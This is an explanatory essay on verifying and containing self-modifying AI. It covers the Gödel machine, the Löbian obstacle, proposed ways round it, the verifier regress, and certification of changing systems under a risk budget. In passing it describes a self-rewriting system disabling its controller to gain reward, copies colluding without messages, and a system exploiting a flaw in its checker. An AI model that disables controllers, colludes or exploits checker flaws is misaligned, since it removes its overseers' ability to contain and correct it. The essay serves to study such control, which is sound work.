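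In 2003, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and the reward it is supposed to maximize. It makes a change only after proving that the change will bring more expected reward than continuing to look for a better one.

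The proof that a Gödel machine needs before it rewrites itself is about reward, not containment. If disabling a controller would increase the reward, the machine might prove this and disable it. Engineers would have to keep the controller out of the machine's reach or require a separate proof that every rewrite respects the limits. The machine would also pass over useful rewrites if it couldn't prove that they would increase the reward.

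The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, replaces proof with testing. An AI model proposes changes to the code of a programming agent. The system scores each new version on programming tasks and keeps a collection of versions to build on. This makes self-improvement practical, but tests can miss rare faults. A version that misbehaves on one task in 1,000 has an 82% chance of completing 200 tasks without misbehaving. Programming scores are also no evidence that a change has left the safeguards unchanged, unless someone adds tests for that.

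### The Löbian obstacle

With proof-carrying code, a checker outside the system examines every proof. A system that approves its own successors can't always check them this way. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied this problem, explains that a system able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The system therefore has to judge the successor by general properties, such as the rule the successor uses to choose actions.

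Suppose system A and its successor B follow the same rule. Each acts only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. A would like to reason as follows:

1. B will act only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe, and A may build B.

The second step states that S is sound. A cannot prove this within S because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. With □P standing for "S proves P", *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives it as

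□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, if the formal system S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can now prove that S does not prove P.
3. If S does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to S causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
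4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "P is false" contradicts S, which means that S proves P.

If a formal system S could prove its own soundness for every statement, it would prove every statement, including the false ones. So if an AI system A reasons in S, and S is consistent, A cannot approve its successor B by proving that B's reasoning is sound, even though B reasons exactly as A does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They report in the abstract that they could avoid the obstacle by technical methods but only partly solved the underlying puzzles.

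*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in a formal system S. When the assistant reports a proof that some action is allowed, the machine can conclude that S proves the action is allowed, but not that the action is in fact allowed. To conclude that, it has to get the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed.

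### Ways round the obstacle

A designer could add a rule that lets the machine act whenever it knows that S proves the action is allowed. Weaver shows that this handles the assistant but not every case. One case it doesn't handle involves the statement "n does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1". S can prove that, for every number n, it proves this statement. Either n encodes no such proof, which a calculation will confirm, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove that the statement holds for all n, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

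Another approach is to give each successor a weaker logic than its predecessor, since a stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. The chain must end after a limited number of successors, much as a generation counter stops a replicator. This approach also leaves the later and presumably more capable systems with the weakest logic.

Weaver's own proposal uses *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for stating it. His enlarged system proves that everything it proves is assertible. It avoids a contradiction by leaving out the rule that whatever is assertible is true. He shows that if S is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. A designer could then allow a machine to act on assertible statements, but would still need reasons from outside S to believe that S is sound.

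Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length to show that copies of a program can cooperate. Each copy searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. If the length limit is high enough, both searches succeed. This is a reason to be cautious about letting one copy of a system approve another, because copies with access to each other's code might collude without exchanging any messages.

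Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to systems that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches proofs that certain systems have no reason to prefer rewriting themselves. One proof covers a system that chooses its whole plan at the start, and it assumes that only the system's outward behavior affects the outcome. Such a system gains nothing from a rewrite, because it could have planned the same behavior without one. But it also never has to trust a later version of itself.

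Demski and colleagues first assume that a system deciding one step at a time never makes decisions that work against each other. They find this unsatisfying because the system then trusts itself by making a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about its own decisions. They then try more detailed assumptions. Even a complete result of this kind would show only that a system keeps its present properties, which might include bad ones.

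The obstacle matters less for containment than it may seem, because a controller can require a proof for each change and check every line without trusting the successor's reasoning in general. General trust would have spared Weaver's machine this checking. For a safety property, the checker's axioms only need to be consistent, and people can accept that they are without any system proving its own consistency.

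In 2015, Russell and colleagues thought it was unclear whether anyone could overcome the obstacle for systems that modify themselves. An outside checker doesn't depend on the answer, but it prevents the system from adopting a stronger logic or replacing the checker on its own. The system may also have to give up useful changes that it can't prove safe. MIRI considers it unlikely that real systems would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs.

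### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, raises an objection that applies to outside checkers too. Confidence in a proof depends on its verifier, which must itself be verified, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a person, whom nobody knows how to verify. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error could make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. Yampolskiy concludes that completely certain verification is impossible, even in theory, and that AI is therefore unverifiable and potentially unsafe.

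Yampolskiy is right that certainty is unattainable, but a 1% risk budget doesn't require it. He accepts that more resources can make an error less likely, and suggests that probabilistic methods should provide as much assurance as people are willing to devote resources to. Whether the total risk stays under 1% depends on how quickly the remaining chances of error add up.

A small checker that stays the same keeps the risks from successive changes from adding up. Engineers examine it once, then use it to check the proof for every change, however capable the system that wrote the proof. If there is a 0.1% chance that the checker has a flaw the system can exploit, that chance adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, whether the system makes ten changes or 1,000. The same is true of a defect that many copies share.

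But a system that finds such a flaw can get any change approved. The soundness bugs found in Lean's checker in 2026 suggest that 0.1% may be optimistic. Each new checker could also contain an error. If the checker is replaced five times over ten years, and each replacement is as likely to be flawed as the original, the total risk could reach 0.6%, more than half the budget.

Yampolskiy also quotes Klein, one of the researchers behind the seL4 proof. Klein said that if a system can have truly unexpected behavior, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". This is a good argument against trying to prove that a self-improving system is harmless, but it doesn't apply to verifying the container, as the seL4 proof shows.

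### Certified systems that change

Regulated industries certify a particular version of software for a stated use. When developers change the software, they work out which requirements and parts of the code the change could affect, and verify those again before the new version enters service. The guarantee holds only for the conditions they considered. Scrivens notes that safety within a defined operating domain is the normal kind of guarantee under DO-178C, the current aviation software standard, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars.

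A system that keeps learning in operation doesn't fit this routine, because it has no fixed version to certify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) left such systems out of its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers only models that finish learning before approval and don't change afterward.

Aviation regulators have to be this strict about a model if its output can affect flight safety. In containment, the controller can be frozen while the contained system keeps changing. If the controller needs a change, its developers can prepare the new version separately and keep the old one running until they have verified the new one.

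Faster verification makes frequent changes possible, but each change can still carry risk. AI agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proof of the xv6 teaching kernel after a change. A controller that changed every 35 minutes would go through about 150,000 versions in ten years. If each approval carried its own risk, for example because people had to review a new specification, keeping the total risk over those ten years to 1% would limit the risk per change to about 7 in 100 million. With one change a month, the limit would be about 8 in 100,000.
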